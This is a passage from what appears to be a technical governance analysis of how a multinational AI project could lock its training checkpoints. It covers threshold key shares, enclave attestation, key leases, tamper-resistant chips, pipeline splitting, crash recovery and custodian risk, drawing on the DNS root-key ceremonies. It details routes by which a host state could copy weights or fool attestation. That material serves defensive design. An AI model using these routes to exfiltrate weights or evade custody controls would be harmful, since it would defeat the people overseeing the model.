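| Request to restart | A member asks to open the checkpoint | Fingerprint of the wrapped key, the machines that will load it and the reason |
| Opening | At least six custodians send decryption shares | Who answered, and when |
| Resumption | Operators load the checkpoint and continue | Fingerprint of the next checkpoint, under a new data key |

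Before answering a request, each custodian compares the fingerprint in it with the one in the log to confirm that it is opening the file the members voted on. The custodians send their decryption shares encrypted to the machine named in the request and keep them out of the log, because anyone who found six of them there could recover the data key. Every member keeps a copy of the log, and each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so no member can rewrite it without the others noticing.

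The custodians can refuse to help open a checkpoint only before it is first opened. If the members restart on day 80 and halt again on day 90, the new checkpoint gets a new data key, but anyone who kept the old key can still open the day-80 file.

The agreement must also say whether a custodian may withhold its share after a valid vote to resume. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could probably win such a vote alone. If the other custodians then had to cooperate, the encryption would add no protection beyond the voting rules. Members could also match shares to votes, since Shamir's method lets an important member hold several shares, but the most likely host would then hold the most.

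A clean log shows only that nobody opened the checkpoint through the official procedure. Six custodians could meet in private, combine their shares and open it without leaving an entry. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that a quorum could even sell a working decryption key that reveals nothing about who made it. They propose a scheme that makes such a key traceable to its makers. This would help the members assign blame, but it would not undo the decryption.

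### What the lock guarantees

Nobody can open the stored file with fewer than six of the custodians' current shares, and each decryption share obtained for that file counts toward the six. This holds as long as nobody breaks the encryption and the custodians created the key properly. The host is a custodian, so it needs shares from five others, which it could get through their help, their mistakes or its spies. If too many shares are lost, the members can't open their own checkpoint, which is a reason not to set the quorum too high.

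Encryption protects only the copy that the program encrypted. The host could have copied the weights at any time before that, since the chips need them in readable form to train the model. The other members also cannot tell whether the encrypted file holds the real checkpoint, because encrypted data looks random. A host that controlled the software could submit 12 terabytes of random data and keep the real checkpoint. The members would not find out until they tried to restart, unless they decrypted an occasional checkpoint during the run.

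The data key is the easiest thing to steal because it exists in plain form on the machine that encrypts the file. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Generate data keys* tells customers to remove the plain key from memory "as soon as possible" after use. AWS does not track the key after issuing it. In the example project, the encrypting machine is in the host's data centre, and the key is only 32 bytes, short enough to write down by hand. Anyone who copied it before the program erased it could open the file without asking any custodian.

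## What keeps a host from copying the model while it is being trained?

No measure available today would reliably keep a host from copying a model trained on machines the host controls. The members could train inside enclaves (protected areas of the chips), use chips that release weights only in encrypted form, or split the model so that no country ever holds all of it. Of these, only enclaves are on the market, and their makers do not promise protection against an owner who opens the machine.

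### Why the running model is exposed

Encryption protects a stored checkpoint, but at every training step the chips multiply the weights by numbers that represent the training data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) points out that this kind of calculation needs direct access to the weights. In the example project, the host's machines would therefore hold readable weights for 80 days. An administrator with full control of those machines could save an unencrypted copy at any time. Sending the full 12 terabytes over a single 100-gigabit network link takes 16 minutes.

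Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, producing an encrypted result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method was not mature enough for the scale and speed that inference requires. Training is more demanding because each step also traces the errors back through the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the predictions.

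The custodians could also apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, so that each holds a share of every weight and computes on its shares. Custodians who add their shares of two secret numbers obtain shares of the sum, but multiplication is harder. In the toy example, two of three custodians can recover a number because its shares lie on a straight line. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so recovering the product takes all three. To return to a quorum of two, the custodians have to exchange messages after multiplying. A training run would need these exchanges among nine countries for every layer of the model at every step.

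Nobody appears to have published the overhead of training a frontier-sized model by either method. Even a hundredfold slowdown would stretch the 100-day run to about 27 years.

### How an enclave receives a key

An enclave encrypts whatever it writes to the machine's ordinary memory with a key that other software on the machine cannot read, so an administrator who inspects that memory sees only scrambled data. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded program, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who receives this signed statement, called an attestation, can check that a genuine chip has loaded a particular program.

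NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how the owner of a finished model can make a decryption key conditional on attestation. In NVIDIA's version one key service releases the key. The project's custodians could take over that role:

1. The members agree on one version of the training program and record its measurement.
2. The host starts the program in enclaves on its machines.
3. A verifier that the custodians control sends each enclave a new random number. The enclave includes the number in its signed report, so the host cannot reuse an old report.
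4. The verifier compares the report with the approved values for the program, the CPU (the main processor) and the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* states that the system must withhold the key if anything does not match.
5. At least six custodians send their decryption shares through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
6. The program decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and resumes training. It encrypts each new checkpoint before writing it to a drive.

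This fixes the main weakness of ordinary checkpoint encryption, because the data key never exists in readable form outside an enclave. The method does not help on the first day, when the weights are still random numbers and there is no checkpoint to unlock. The members would have to withhold something else until the host's machines passed the check, such as the keys for the connection to the other half of the chips. The enclaves could then generate the starting weights themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner cannot read them directly.

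A product of this kind already exists for finished models. OPAQUE, which sells enclave software, published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian both sign the manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved programs. The enclave must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the enclave must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

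Such a key lease would let the custodians stop the run by declining to renew it. But it depends on the enclave erasing the key as instructed, and Siddique cautions that a change of state in the software does not prove that the machine has cleared its memory. The specification has not reached version 1.0. In Siddique's public demonstration, which used synthetic attestations instead of real hardware, the program released a placeholder key when the measurement was approved and refused when it had changed. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

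### What the members would have to approve

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. As Siddique puts it, an approved application with an export function "still has that function". Every training program needs an export function to save checkpoints, so the members would have to read the code and confirm that it encrypts each checkpoint with their joint public key and cannot send weights out any other way. The company that wrote the program might not want eight foreign governments to read it.

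The program also changes during a run. Marin's engineers replaced part of their model's architecture to stop its loss spikes. In an enclave, such a repair would give the program a new measurement, which all the members would have to approve before training could continue. The fault would also be harder to find, because enclaves disable debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces. The engineers would see only the logs that the approved program writes.

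Members could shorten the delay by keeping a joint team of reviewers on call. But the reviewers would be under pressure to approve repairs quickly while thousands of chips stood idle, and that is when a careless reviewer, or one the host had recruited, could do the most damage.

### How much enclaves slow training

Calculations on the GPU itself lose almost no speed in an enclave. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang of Phala, an enclave company, measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) treats only the chip packages as trusted, so the machines must encrypt everything that passes between packages.

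In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) traced the delays on machines with eight GPUs. The CPU needs 26 microseconds to launch a calculation on a B300 in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 normally, and a single training step can involve thousands of launches. Each exchange between GPUs takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer. In Blackwell, the B300's generation, the switch between the GPUs also lies outside the protected area. It can no longer add up their results in transit, so the GPUs must do this themselves.

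Most measurements of confidential computing's overhead cover inference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that standard software loses 30 to 40% of its throughput, and that careful configuration avoids nearly all of the loss. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for inference on a B300 system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found that the penalty on the older H100 was small and shrank as batches and inputs grew.

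| Measured by | Work | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all the weights | Eight H200 | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning all the weights | Eight B300 | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | Eight H200 or B300 | 30–32% |
| Yin and Wang | Inference | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
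| Asad and Grunseid | Inference, tuned software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Chrapek | Inference | H100 | 4–8% |

Of these workloads, fine-tuning all the weights is the closest to a pretraining run. If throughput fell by 18 to 21%, the 100-day run would take 122 to 127 days. Verma and Drean ran each setting only once, and they work for Tinfoil, which sells inference in enclaves. Each test also used only one machine, whereas a frontier run connects thousands.

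Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that frontier models do not fit in a single enclave, so many enclaves have to check one another. Newer hardware makes each protected area larger. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections within a rack of 72 GPUs. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, and the links between them would still need protection.

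Confidential mode would slow the project's training for the whole run. A host that had obtained a readable copy of the model could turn the mode off and finish training at full speed.

### When the host owns the hardware

Cloud companies offer enclaves so that customers can keep their data from the company's staff and from other customers. The design assumes that an attacker has administrator access and works through software. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's system protects against an administrator who reads memory or copies weights from a drive, but not against physical attack or side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak from a working chip. Cohere's *Security Model*, for another commercial enclave service, also lists deep physical access among the remaining risks. A host government can get that access by taking a machine to a laboratory and keeping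 it for months.

Researchers published physical attacks on commercial enclaves in 2025, and OPAQUE refers its users to such research and does not claim to have solved the problem. An attack on one chip could affect more than one machine because, as Help Net Security explains, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. A host with one such key might trick the custodians into thinking they were sending their shares to an enclave. The custodians could limit the damage by accepting only chips on an agreed list, but a host that compromised a listed chip would still pass.

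The host might also seek the chip manufacturer's help. Attestations are trustworthy only if the manufacturer keeps its signing keys secret and certifies only genuine chips. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are American companies, and MacAskill's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States. If the American government persuaded one of these companies to certify a false enclave, the other members would have no technical way to detect it. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using enclaves to verify AI agreements, because outsiders cannot easily check that a chip does what its maker claims.

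One answer is to protect the building as well as the chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that should keep trained models safe from the most capable states. The design divides each site into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It uses formal methods, which check a design by mathematical proof, on the most sensitive components. The report describes the technology as proven and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now.

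RAND's design is for inference, and its restrictions would be hard to apply to training. It keeps the software fixed, but engineers repair a training program while it runs. It also limits outside connections, but two sites that train one model together normally exchange large amounts of data. Finally, the design assumes that the site's operator wants to keep intruders out. In the multinational project, the operator's own government is the party suspected of trying to copy the model, and it decides who may enter the site.

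The members could still borrow parts of the design if the whole run stayed in one building with an international staff. Gloria Z observes that a cable's capacity physically limits how much data can leave through it. If the only outgoing line carried one megabit per second, enough for text logs, copying out the full checkpoint would take three years. The weights alone, at two bytes each, would take 185 days, so less than half of them could leave during the 80 days of training. Network taps could provide evidence that no other line was in use, and inspectors at the doors would have to look for drives.

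### Chips that encrypt what they export

Chips could also come with built-in protection against their owners. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with all its memory and a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the secure processor, which could block or encrypt it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and permanently disable itself, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

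The secure processor could let weights leave only in encrypted form, readable only by other flexHEG chips or by particular ones. The host could then copy the exported file but couldn't use it on ordinary GPUs. The members would write such rules into the secure processor's firmware, its built-in software. The firmware would accept an update only if a quorum of authorised parties had signed it, and the project could again set the quorum at six of nine. The device could also require regular updates for the chip to keep working, which would make it a form of chip licence.

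FlexHEG is designed to resist tampering by its owner, even if the owner is a state. Petrie and colleagues want the hardware and software to be open source so that every member can inspect them, and they also suggest random inspections of the supply chain. If this worked, the members would no longer have to trust one manufacturer's signing keys.

Nobody has shown that controls built into chips can work at the required level of security. Petrie and colleagues expected development to take several years and were uncertain how secure the result would be. They described a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, which was not meant to meet all their security requirements. A year later, Barnett and colleagues still rated such controls "low" in technological readiness. The project would also need the new chips before training started, because they would not protect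 a readable copy the host had already made on an older cluster.

### Splitting the model across countries

The members could avoid relying on the host's hardware by never giving it the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, a common way to train large models, engineers divide the layers into consecutive stages, and each group of chips computes one stage. Each group passes its results to the next and later receives gradients back. If different countries ran different stages, each would see only its own weights and the results and gradients it exchanged with the others.

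This leaves a gap when participants change places, because someone who works on each stage can collect the whole model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. They rejected cryptographic methods because of their overhead at scale. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops training across many independent computers.

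Suppose a model has two stages, and each multiplies its input by one number. The first multiplies by 6 and the second by 12, so the model multiplies by 72. The first participant picks a random number, say 2, multiplies its own weight by 2 and tells the second to divide by 2. The weights become 12 and 6, and the model still multiplies by 72. After another change with the number 3, they are 36 and 2. Someone who copied the first stage at the beginning and the second stage at the end has weights of 6 and 2, so their copy multiplies by 12 instead of 72.

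In a real model, a random invertible matrix T takes the place of the random number. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the participants replace V with V·T and U with T⁻¹·U, then discard T. T and T⁻¹ cancel when the stages run together. To combine a stage from one period with a stage from another, a thief needs the product of all the T matrices applied between those periods. For the one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, each T contains about four million numbers.

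Long and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, the smallest with 124 million weights. The final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training. Switching to a new matrix every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time, but they ran the tests on a single machine, so that figure does not include delays between distant sites. They used the Muon optimizer, which averages the gradients but not their squares. Adam also averages the squares, and that average does not transform with the weights as simply.

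They then imitated a thief who had copied every layer of the one-billion-weight Llama model, each from a different period. The combined model performed about as poorly as one with random weights, and retraining it to a usable level took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. If the share were 60% in the example, the host would need 48 project days to get back to the point of the halt and another 20 to finish. That would take 136 days on its half of the chips, compared with 40 days with a readable checkpoint and 200 from scratch.

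The 60% figure is for repairing a full set of mismatched pieces. A host that ran its own stages throughout would instead hold a large, consistent part of the model and nothing of the rest. Rebuilding the missing layers would probably take less training than starting over, but the experiment does not show how much less.

The method also assumes that an attacker controls a small fraction of the machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting all S stages over T periods as (T − 2)·(3pR)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each stage. With nine stages, five copies of each and an attacker with 1% of the machines, the chance over 20 periods is less than one in a million. Without the random matrices, the same attacker would have about a 2% chance over 20 periods and more than a 90% chance over 100. The formula does not apply to a host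 with half of the machines. If the project assigned stages at random, that host would have about a 75% chance of holding a complete, matching model at any given moment.

The project would therefore have to give the host a fixed part of the model. With half the chips, the host would naturally run half the layers. If it ran only one ninth, its chips would be idle most of the time while the other eight members' chips did the remaining work, and the run would take about 178 days instead of 100. The host could still try to steal the other parts. The random matrices would help prevent this if each of the other eight members held its own stages. If the matrices changed every 100 steps, which is every 72 minutes in the example, spies would have to take all the missing stages from the same 72-minute interval.

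Splitting the weights also makes the model harder to examine. Long and colleagues warn that their method prevents safety evaluations that need access to the weights, and suggest that participants monitor the model's behaviour together. The members of a halted project would probably want to study the weights to decide whether to resume. To do that, they would have to bring the stages together on machines in some member's territory, and whoever controlled those machines could then copy the whole model.

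## How can the project recover from crashes and lost keys if its checkpoints are locked?

The project can let its machines reopen recent checkpoints automatically after a crash, under a permission that the custodians keep renewing. The members can protect against lost keys by setting the quorum low enough to tolerate a few missing shares, and by restoring those shares before too many are gone. Both remedies also help a hostile host a little, because they give it more time near a working key or more places to steal a share from.

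### How often a large run stops

The chips in a training run work in step, so a single failed GPU can halt the whole job until it restarts from a checkpoint, as *MoFa* (2025) explains. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of those.

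If each of the 419 restarts had waited 30 minutes for six custodians to check the request and send their decryption shares, the delays would have totaled 210 hours, or almost nine days. In the actual run, Meta kept its effective training time above 90%, so all the interruptions together took up at most 5.4 days.

Bigger clusters stop more often. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that GPU failures alone give a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of a breakdown in any three hours. If failures occur randomly at a steady rate, that means one every 75 minutes on average. Waiting 30 minutes for the custodians each time would stretch a 100-day run to 140 days. Meta's cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra. At Meta's failure rate per chip, a run of that size would stop every half hour, and the same wait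 would double its length. Newer chips and better software may have lowered the rate since.

A quorum of custodians would bring back a manual step that developers have worked hard to remove from restarts, and would spread it over six countries. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company, which owns TikTok, keeps spare machines that have already passed their self-checks. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 10.87 times faster, and one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Small clusters also use automatic restarts, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses chains of them in pretraining on 504 GPUs. Salamandra, a family of language models with up to 40 billion weights, was trained without such automation. Each time an error stopped a run, someone had to submit a new job by hand, according to the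 *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

The custodians could answer faster by having servers reply automatically. Before a large job can load its checkpoint, it has to rebuild the connections between its chips, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs, according to *FFTrainer*. Servers in six countries could send their shares in that time. But they would approve hundreds of requests that nobody reads, so a host that had just seized the site could get its own request approved too.

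### Recovery under a key lease

A key lease removes the custodians from each restart and asks them for a decision at fixed intervals. OPAQUE designed its lease for finished models. For training, one could work like this:

1. Before the run starts, at least six custodians approve the first lease. The enclaves generate a random lease key, which never leaves them in readable form.
2. Whenever the program saves a checkpoint, it wraps the data key twice, once with the custodians' joint public key and once with the lease key.
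3. When a machine fails, the surviving enclaves check the attestation of its replacement and pass it the lease key. The program then unwraps the data key, loads the last good checkpoint and continues.
4. Before the lease runs out, each custodian signs a renewal that contains the new expiry date and a fresh random number from the enclaves. Six signatures extend the lease.
5. If six signatures do not arrive, the program saves a last checkpoint under the joint public key alone. The enclaves then erase the lease key, the data keys and the weights in their memory.

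After the last step, the checkpoint is locked in the way a halt requires. To halt the run, the custodians stop renewing the lease. They could also send a stop command, but a host that had seized the site could block it by cutting the cable. That would block the renewals too, so the lease would still lapse.

With a quorum of six, any four of the nine custodians can end the lease by not signing a renewal, because only five are then left to sign. This shifts power towards members who want to stop. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could by itself win a vote to resume, but it would then need five other founders to sign every renewal. Four small members could block a run that everyone else wanted. If the members think this makes blocking too easy, they can require fewer signatures for a renewal, say five, and keep six for opening a halted checkpoint.

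Crashes would then delay the project about as long as they delay a company, with three exceptions. The first is when every machine loses power at once. The lease key exists only in the enclaves' memory, so the custodians would have to open a checkpoint themselves. This should be rare in a project with several sites.

Software changes are a more frequent problem. Meta's maintenance, which included upgrades to firmware and to the operating system's core, interrupted training at least once a day. Like a repair to the training program, such an upgrade can change an enclave's measurement, and the surviving enclaves would not pass the lease key to that machine until the members had approved the new version. The project could approve upgrades in batches or freeze most of its software for the length of the run, but it would have to accept some known faults.

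Some faults also go unnoticed for a while. ByteDance's system found 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, apparently across all the clusters that used it. Implicit failures raise no error message, and the system detects them when the loss or the size of the gradients jumps fivefold. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that by then the fault is already corrupting the training. The latest checkpoint may therefore be damaged, so the lease also has to cover several earlier ones.

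All of this depends on the enclaves, because on ordinary machines the host's administrators could copy the lease key on the first day and ignore every expiry date.

### How long a lease should last

A long lease keeps the run going when a network fault or a holiday prevents the custodians from answering, but it also gives a host more time after a seizure. In the table, the custodians renew each lease halfway through. An outage that begins just before a renewal is due therefore stops the run if it lasts half a lease, and a host that seizes the site just after a renewal has a whole lease left. The host trains on its half of the chips at 1,000 steps a day, and 40,000 steps remain on day 80.

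| Lease | Shortest outage that stops the run | Longest the host can continue | Steps the host completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 minutes | One hour | About 40 |
| One day | 12 hours | One day | 1,000 |
| One week | 3.5 days | One week | 7,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 30,000 |

These limits hold only if the enclaves have the correct time, and the host might set the machines' clocks back. To limit the damage, each lease could also make the enclaves stop after the number of training steps that all the project's chips can do in one lease. A host with a false clock could then do at most twice the number of steps in the table, which would still be enough to finish the run under a 30-day lease.

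The extra steps alone would not help the host much, since the approved program encrypts every checkpoint it saves, including the final one. The extra time would help more, because the seized machines hold readable weights and a working key until the lease lapses, and the host can try physical attacks on them. An attack that takes weeks in a laboratory would be too slow for a one-day lease, unless the host had practised on identical machines beforehand.

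An accidental lapse does much less harm, because it locks the checkpoint without destroying it. The project would lose the hours it takes to reach six custodians and restart the cluster. One day therefore looks like a reasonable period before a lapse. Network faults between governments rarely last 12 hours, particularly if the custodians have a second line such as a satellite link, and even a careless custodian can find someone to sign within that time.

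### When custodians lose their shares

A lease helps only while the members can still assemble a quorum to open a locked checkpoint. On 21 November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional body for cryptographers, announced that it could not read the result of its election. Its members had voted through Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to help decrypt the result, so that no two could work it out or read anyone's vote. One trustee had irretrievably lost his part, in what IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

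The association declared the election void and opened a new one the same day, to run until 20 December. The trustee resigned and was replaced. The association also promised a written procedure for trustees and a quorum of two out of three, which would let two trustees act without the third, as the old rule did not. The mistake delayed the association by about a month. In the example project, the same mistake would lose the members 80 days of training on all their chips.

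The members can estimate both risks when they choose a quorum. Suppose each of the nine custodians has a chance p of losing its share during a halt, independently of the others. With a quorum of t, the members are locked out if at least 10 − t shares are gone:

Lock-out = Σ C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9−k), for k from 10 − t to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k custodians out of nine. For capture, suppose that each of the other eight custodians has a chance q of yielding its share to the host, through pressure, persuasion or theft. The host already holds one share and needs t − 1 more:

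Capture = Σ C(8, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(8−k), for k from t − 1 to 8

With a quorum of six, a lock-out requires at least four losses. There are 126 ways to choose four custodians, so with p at 5%, the chance of exactly four losses is 126 × 0.05^4 × 0.95^5, or 0.061%. Including the chances of five or more losses brings the total to 0.064%. The table uses 5% for both p and q.

| Quorum | Lock-out | Capture by the host |
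|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 0.003% | 0.037% |
| Six of nine | 0.064% | 0.0015% |
| Seven of nine | 0.84% | 0.00004% |
| Nine of nine | 37% | Practically nil |

The cryptologists' old rule matches the last row. With a 5% chance of loss per trustee, a three-of-three quorum fails 14% of the time and a two-of-three quorum fails 0.7% of the time.

The lock-out column assumes that the host contributes its share when the members want to restart. The host may refuse if the members want to move the run out of its territory. With a threshold of six shares out of nine, they must then find six among the other eight, which raises the chance of a lock-out ninefold, to 0.58%.

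The same arithmetic applies to leases. If each custodian misses 5% of its renewals at random and there are no retries, a renewal that needs six signatures fails 0.064% of the time. Over a 100-day run, daily renewals would have a 6% chance of causing at least one accidental stop, while hourly renewals would cause one or two stops on average.

### Why allies would not fail independently

The 5% figures are assumptions, since no government has ever held such a share. The bigger weakness is that the table multiplies the custodians' chances of failure, which is valid only if the failures are independent. The custodians in a multinational project would mostly be allies, so their failures could be correlated.

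Five of MacAskill's nine founders, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. With a quorum of five, they could open the checkpoint by themselves, and the table's 0.037% would mean little. With a quorum of six, the United States would also need to win over at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. American forces are stationed in Japan, South Korea and Germany, and the Netherlands is a fellow member of NATO.

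Suppose there is a 1% chance of a crisis, such as a war in which the allies depend on the host, and that in a crisis each custodian's chance of yielding rises from 5% to 50%. With a quorum of six of nine, the chance of capture rises from 0.0015% to 0.36%, about 240 times as high, and nearly all of that risk comes from the crisis. Raising the quorum to seven would reduce the chance of capture to 0.14% but increase the chance of a lock-out from 0.064% to 0.84%.

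Choosing less similar custodians would probably help more than raising the quorum. An international body, or a member not allied with the host, would not yield for the same reasons as the others. But members might find it harder to agree on such a custodian, and it might refuse to cooperate for its own reasons.

Shares can also be lost together. If all nine custodians store their shares on the same model of device, one faulty update could erase every share, so they should use devices from different makers. Custodians can also become unavailable together, as in 2020, when the pandemic kept most of the custodians of one of the internet's most important keys at home.

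### The root-key ceremonies of 2020

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect the system's answers from forgery, and the chain of signatures ends at a single key, the root key signing key. IANA, which the non-profit ICANN runs through an affiliate, keeps this key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without revealing the key. IANA uses the key at public ceremonies, which custodians from around the world attend.

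Today the modules respond only when three of seven custodians take part. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the custodians to come from separate organisations with no ties to the operator. Each custodian has a smart card. RIPE NCC (2020), which administers internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, says the cards are kept in deposit boxes inside one safe and the module in another. The custodians take home only the mechanical keys to their boxes.

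IANA scheduled its fortieth ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California. During routine maintenance the day before, staff found a fault that "disables access to one of the secure safes" (Davies 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). The quorum could not get around the fault because every custodian depended on the same safes. Repairs began on Friday 14 February. On Saturday evening, Davies announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, just over three days late (Davies 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

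The delay did no damage because IANA holds its ceremonies before the signatures run out, so it could promise uninterrupted service. It could also have moved the ceremony to a complete replica of the facility in Culpeper, Virginia, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). The project could take both precautions by renewing its leases well before they expire and keeping the encrypted checkpoint in more than one country, since a quorum of keys is useless if a fire destroys the only copy. Unlike IANA, which keeps its cards together, the project should store its key shares in separate places.

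The pandemic was a harder test because the custodians could not travel. IANA normally renews the signatures every three months, and the material it had signed in February was valid only until the end of June, according to InfoQ (2020). In March, IANA's staff suggested using three custodians' cards without the custodians present, either by having them send their keys in advance or by drilling open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on the mailing list that this "will shatter confidence" in the whole model. Damas, one of the custodians, called a forced opening by ICANN's staff, perhaps with a locksmith, the least desirable but most likely option.

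ICANN found a milder solution. Its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020) describes how the custodians sent their keys to different ICANN staff members in Los Angeles and followed the ceremony online. Only seven people were in the facility, and they signed enough material for nine months, three times the usual amount, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

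This is probably the closest real parallel to choosing a lease length. Signing for nine months protected the system from further disruption, but it postponed the custodians' next chance to refuse by six months. For one ceremony, the operator's own employees held the credentials that were supposed to keep the operator in check. Everyone involved seems to have trusted ICANN, and the live stream made abuse difficult. The members of a halted AI project could not do the same, because sending shares to officials in the host country would give the host its quorum. Their agreement should rule this out even in an emergency, and the custodians should keep their shares in their own countries, where the host cannot drill open the boxes.

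### Backup shares

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate steps for custodians who cannot attend, a compromised key and a lost key. The steps for a lost key involve a second group of people, called recovery key share holders. The example project could protect its shares in simpler ways.

Each custodian could keep a second copy of its share in another vault. If each copy has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing both is only 0.25%, and a lock-out with a quorum of six out of nine becomes almost impossible. But a thief could then steal the share from either vault. If a custodian's 5% chance of yielding its share came entirely from theft, and each vault carried that risk, the chance of capture would rise from 0.0015% to about 0.04%, as high as with a quorum of five.

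A better method is to divide each national share again, for example among three agencies of the same government, any two of which can rebuild it. If each piece has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing a national share and the chance of having it stolen both fall to 0.7%. The chances of lock-out and of capture by theft are then both below one in a million, again assuming independence. This protects a country from careless officials and from spies. It does not protect against a head of government who decides to help the host, because all three agencies will probably follow the order.

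The members can also look for missing shares before they need them. Every three months, each custodian could use its share on a small test file that the project has encrypted with the joint public key, and the others could check the result as they would any decryption share. If the members restore any missing share at once, they are locked out only when four custodians lose their shares in the same quarter. If the 5% risk of loss is for one year, the chance of such a lockout in a year is about 0.0013%, one fiftieth of the figure without tests.

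### Restoring a share or replacing a custodian

The other custodians can restore a lost share without revealing the key or their own shares. Suppose custodian 2 in the toy example has lost its share. Custodians 1 and 3 hold 10 and 5, and since the shares lie on a straight line, the missing one is halfway between theirs. Halving a number modulo 11 is the same as multiplying it by 6, so custodian 1 computes 6 × 10, which is 5 modulo 11, and custodian 3 computes 6 × 5, which is 8 modulo 11. These add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, the lost share.

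If custodians 1 and 3 sent those results to custodian 2, it could double them and learn both shares. So they first agree on a random number, say 4. Custodian 1 adds it to its result and sends 9, and custodian 3 subtracts it from its result and sends 4. The sum is still 13, but custodian 2 can't learn anything about either sender's share from that sender's number alone. In the real project, six custodians would do the same with larger numbers. They could also compute a tenth share for a new member this way.

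Restoring a lost share takes six working shares, the same number needed to open a checkpoint. If three custodians lose their shares, the remaining six can still restore them, but after a fourth loss nobody can. The members should therefore restore the first lost share immediately rather than rely on the three spares.

Lost key shares are easier to deal with during training, because the enclaves still have the weights in readable form. Until the lease expires, the custodians can create a new joint key and have the program encrypt its next checkpoint with it. The members would need to sign their approval of this change with keys they store apart from their shares. The change would also need as much scrutiny as a restart, because a host that substituted its own public key could read every later checkpoint.

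Replacing a custodian is harder than restoring a share, because the old custodian may keep its share. IANA occasionally changes custodians during its public ceremonies, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), but there the operator keeps the cards, whereas the project's custodians would hold their shares at home. To exclude a custodian, the others would refresh their shares without it, which makes its old share useless unless five other custodians have also kept their old shares.

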